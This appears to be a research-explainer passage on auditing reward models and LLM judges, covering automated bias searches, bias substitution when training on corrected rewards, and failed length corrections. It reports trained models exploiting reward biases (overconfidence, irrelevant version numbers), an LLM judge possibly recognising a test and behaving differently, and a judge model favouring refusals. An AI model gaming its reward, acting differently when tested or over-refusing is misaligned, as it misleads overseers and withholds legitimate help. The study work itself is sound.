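The result is also only indirect evidence about audits of preference models. The survey's main risk was that people would say one thing and do another. This hardly applies to a reward model, which applies the same function to every text, although an LLM judge might recognise a test and respond differently. The risk for an auditor is that a rewritten answer may differ from an ordinary one in many unrecorded ways, whereas the Swiss voter and the survey respondent both judged a short description of a person. The closest equivalent to the Swiss test would be to estimate effects from crossed answers, use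 them to predict which of two ordinary answers to a prompt will score higher, and count how often the prediction is right.

### Redundant spaces and invented details

An experiment can test only the attributes that somebody thought of varying. Wang and colleagues automated the search for others. They define a bias as an attribute that raises the reward on average but that a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disprefers when it compares the two versions. The search runs as follows:

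1. Several language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention bias, so that it won't simply repeat the biases already known from the literature.
3. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute, and the researchers measure the change in reward and the judge's preference.
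4. The most promising attributes survive, a language model proposes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

The remaining candidates are then tested on new prompts and with three different rewriting models. The search covered 20 topics and ended with 17 candidates from seven of them. On a final, unseen set of prompts, ten of the 17 passed the tests for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest of the ten is a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo.

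| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two attributes, but these attributes were presumably kept because the judge scored them so much lower. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces on most of the other conversational topics. Few auditors would have thought to test for triple spaces, and a sample of ordinary answers would rarely contain them.

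More worryingly, the search had found that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that the preference was broader, so they tested answers with specific invented details about the event. The details raised the reward by 2.52 (±0.51), but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6% of the time.

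Most of these findings rely only on the judge and a manual check by the researchers, and some are debatable. One of the ten is a suggestion that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. The reward model favored this suggestion and the judge did not, but many people would also favor it.

The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the first round found them most reliably if some sampled answers had the attribute and others lacked it. If no sampled answer has an attribute, the search can find it only through later variations, as it did with triple spaces. The prompts were synthetic too, so the search doesn't establish how often these preferences would matter in real use.

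### Concepts from ordinary pairs

Other researchers start from answers that people received in ordinary use. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected 27,734 pairs of answers from three datasets of human preferences, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, and had three LLM judges choose the better answer in each pair. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other within each pair, and trained a small network to describe every difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then named each feature from its five strongest examples, and a second model checked whether the name fitted 100 other examples, a test that 18 names passed.

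All three judges tended to favour answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favour flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 especially favoured refusals. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than Reddit users about advice such as filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance equipment. The Reddit comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Either the two have nearly opposite preferences, or something other than the text, such as when a comment appeared, affected the users' votes.

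The named features also leave much of the judges' choices unexplained. They predicted them with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those features had names that passed the check.

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, had a language model propose the concepts directly and then estimated their weights in eight subject areas. Each concept's weight in an area is the sum of a shared part and an area-specific part, which works like an interaction between the concept and the area. To go beyond correlation, they also instructed language models to write answers with the concepts that a judge seemed to value most, and the judge consistently preferred these answers. This intervention is broad, because an instruction to be clearer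 or more specific can improve an answer in many ways at once.

Weights from ordinary pairs can suggest factors for a crossed experiment, but they don't establish what a judge responds to, for the same reason that average scores couldn't distinguish scorers P and Q. Triple spacing is an easy factor to test, because a script can set it exactly and the auditor can cross it with correctness and question type. Crossing it with correctness would show whether extra spaces can lift a wrong answer above a right one, which testing the spaces alone does not. A preference for concrete structures is harder to turn into a factor, since the rewriter has to change what the answer recommends. Either experiment needs new prompts, because a search that keeps the strongest of many candidates will exaggerate their effects. In the search by Wang and colleagues, seven of the 17 attributes failed at least one of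 the final tests, though all had passed an earlier round on separate prompts.

### The answers that training produces

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's answers, so a sample of today's answers may not resemble those the reward model will score next month. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this undermines the usual check on a correction. For example, a developer finds that a reward model favours length, subtracts the part of the score that length predicts, and confirms on the audit data that the preference has gone. But a language model trained on the corrected reward may exploit some other attribute, and the audit data would not reveal it.

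Their proof depends on how training changes a language model. In the standard theory, with the penalty for moving away from the starting model set to 1,

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward)

Suppose that the reward is length + confidence + accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and that only accuracy is worth having. The developer removes length from the reward. If the three attributes have a joint bell-shaped distribution in the starting model's answers, training raises the average of each attribute by the sum of its covariances with the terms in the reward. Taking length out therefore changes the result of training by

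- average confidence: −(correlation of length with confidence)
- average accuracy: −(correlation of length with accuracy)

These correlations are the ones among the starting model's own answers. The table gives four possible starting models.

| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
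| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from the audit data is also the same, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. If long answers contain more hedges, length correlates negatively with confidence, and removing the reward for length makes the trained model sound more confident.

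The proof shows that these cases can occur, but it doesn't show that they are common. Audit data do provide some information about training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

Reweighting can also partly solve this problem. If the audit answers come from the starting model, the auditor can estimate what training will produce by weighting each answer by exp(reward), with reward measured in units of the penalty. This works only for mild training. When rewards within a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 370 unweighted ones. With a standard deviation of 2, they are about as informative as 18. With stronger training, the trained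 model mostly writes answers that the starting model almost never wrote, so the auditor has to generate new ones.

### A length penalty and overconfident answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with the Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues had searched. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and trained four copies at each setting.

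| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Anyone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither open-question accuracy nor confidence, so reinforcement learning in general was not responsible.

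Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mainly because accuracy fell by 0.15. The copies also varied a good deal, with an interval for the lowest accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution. A penalty on length discourages hedging, and earlier work had found that reward models favour answers that sound confident. But the team didn't measure whether the reward for confidence caused the change, so the penalty may have damaged accuracy in some other way, with the small rise in confidence as a by-product. The experiment covers one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts, but it is still good evidence for the practical point, since the damage appeared only in the trained models' own answers and on a measure unrelated to length.

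### A correction that passes its audit

A correction can fail even on the attribute it targets. One published method corrects for length by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length across all the answers, then subtracting that curve from the rewards. A small invented example shows how this can fail.

| Prompt | Length (words) | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0.2 |
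| A | 200 | 0 | −0.6 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 400 | 2 | −0.2 |

Before the correction, length makes no difference to the reward within each prompt. But prompt B has longer answers and higher rewards, so a straight line through all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation to zero but creates a bias against length, because the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 less than the shorter one. The slope reflects a difference between prompts rather than an effect of length, and the same appears to be true of the length correction in the code audit.

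Lamparth and colleagues applied the published method to five reward models. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the correlations within prompts, which the next table gives.

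| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

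On AlpacaEval, three of the four recent reward models ended with a stronger within-prompt correlation with length than they started with, now in favour of short answers. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the correlation became stronger for all four, in favour of long answers. Only the old DeBERTa model clearly improved on both datasets.

The correction had a modest effect on the chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen by the corrected reward won against those chosen by the uncorrected one between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. On GSM8K, accuracy fell most for the Allen AI model, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

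Another correction, from *One Bias After Another*, learns how the reward model represents length by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. It moved the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval towards zero for all five models, and the chosen answers improved for four. For the Allen AI model, it did more harm than the curve-fitting method, with a win rate of 46.2%, so bringing even the right correlation close to zero doesn't ensure better answers. The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely neutral, because the two papers share three authors and the curve-fitting method ran with one untuned setting. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or lowering quality.

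Pooled and within-prompt figures also differ in ordinary checks of a judge's accuracy. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-rated answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Ties made choosing harder still, since two answers to the same prompt received equal ratings about two thirds of the time.

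### A two-stage audit and a recheck

An audit can first use ordinary answers to find attributes and measure how often they occur, then use crossed answers to test their effects, and finally check the result on answers from a newly trained model. The following example is invented.

A company is about to train its software-support chatbot with a reward model. In the first stage, the auditor takes 1,000 real questions and collects four answers to each from the current chatbot. In half of this data, the auditor finds that answers naming a software version seem to score well. In the other half, such answers score 0.60 higher than other answers to the same question. People also check 400 of the answers for correctness and note whether the question was a how-to request. The table below shows the resulting shares.

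In the second stage, the auditor takes 400 new questions, half of them how-to requests, and prepares a correct and a wrong answer to each. A script then copies every answer and adds to each copy a mention of the current version, which is irrelevant to the solution, bringing the total to 1,600 answers.

| Type of answer | Share of ordinary answers | Effect of naming the version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, how-to | 30% | 0.10 |
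| Correct, other | 50% | 0.05 |
| Wrong, how-to | 5% | 0.50 |
| Wrong, other | 15% | 0.40 |

Each effect is estimated from 200 questions. If an effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.7, its margin of error is about ±0.10, so the effects on wrong answers are clear and those on correct answers are doubtful. The four effects average 0.26, or 0.14 when weighted by the ordinary shares. Most of the original 0.60 must therefore come from whatever accompanies version numbers in ordinary answers, such as more careful detail. The interaction is more troubling than either average because an irrelevant version number helps wrong answers most.

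The developer subtracts 0.14 from the reward of every answer that names a version. This repair is crude because it leaves wrong answers with an advantage of 0.26 to 0.36 and slightly penalises correct ones. To test it, the developer trains one copy of the chatbot with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then gives both the same 500 new questions.

| | Current chatbot | Original reward | Corrected reward |
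|---|---|---|---|
| Names a version | 20% | 46% | 24% |
| Links to documentation | 15% | 18% | 39% |
| Average length (words) | 210 | 228 | 224 |
| Correct | 80% | 78% | 77% |

The correction nearly eliminated the growth in version numbers, but links to documentation more than doubled. The links may be useful to readers, or the reward model may reward links even when they are irrelevant. Returning to the second stage with link relevance as a new factor would show which explanation is right.

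The correctness figures are less informative. With 500 answers per model, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the data can't rule out that the correction reduced correctness. Reliably detecting a 3-point loss would take about 2,800 checked answers from each model. People or tests of the solution should do the checking, since a judge may share the reward model's biases.

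Lamparth and colleagues recommend running such a recheck with at least two different starting models, and recording stated confidence and sycophancy as well as length. The auditor should also search the new answers for attributes again, since a list based on the old chatbot's answers can't include a habit that appeared only during training.
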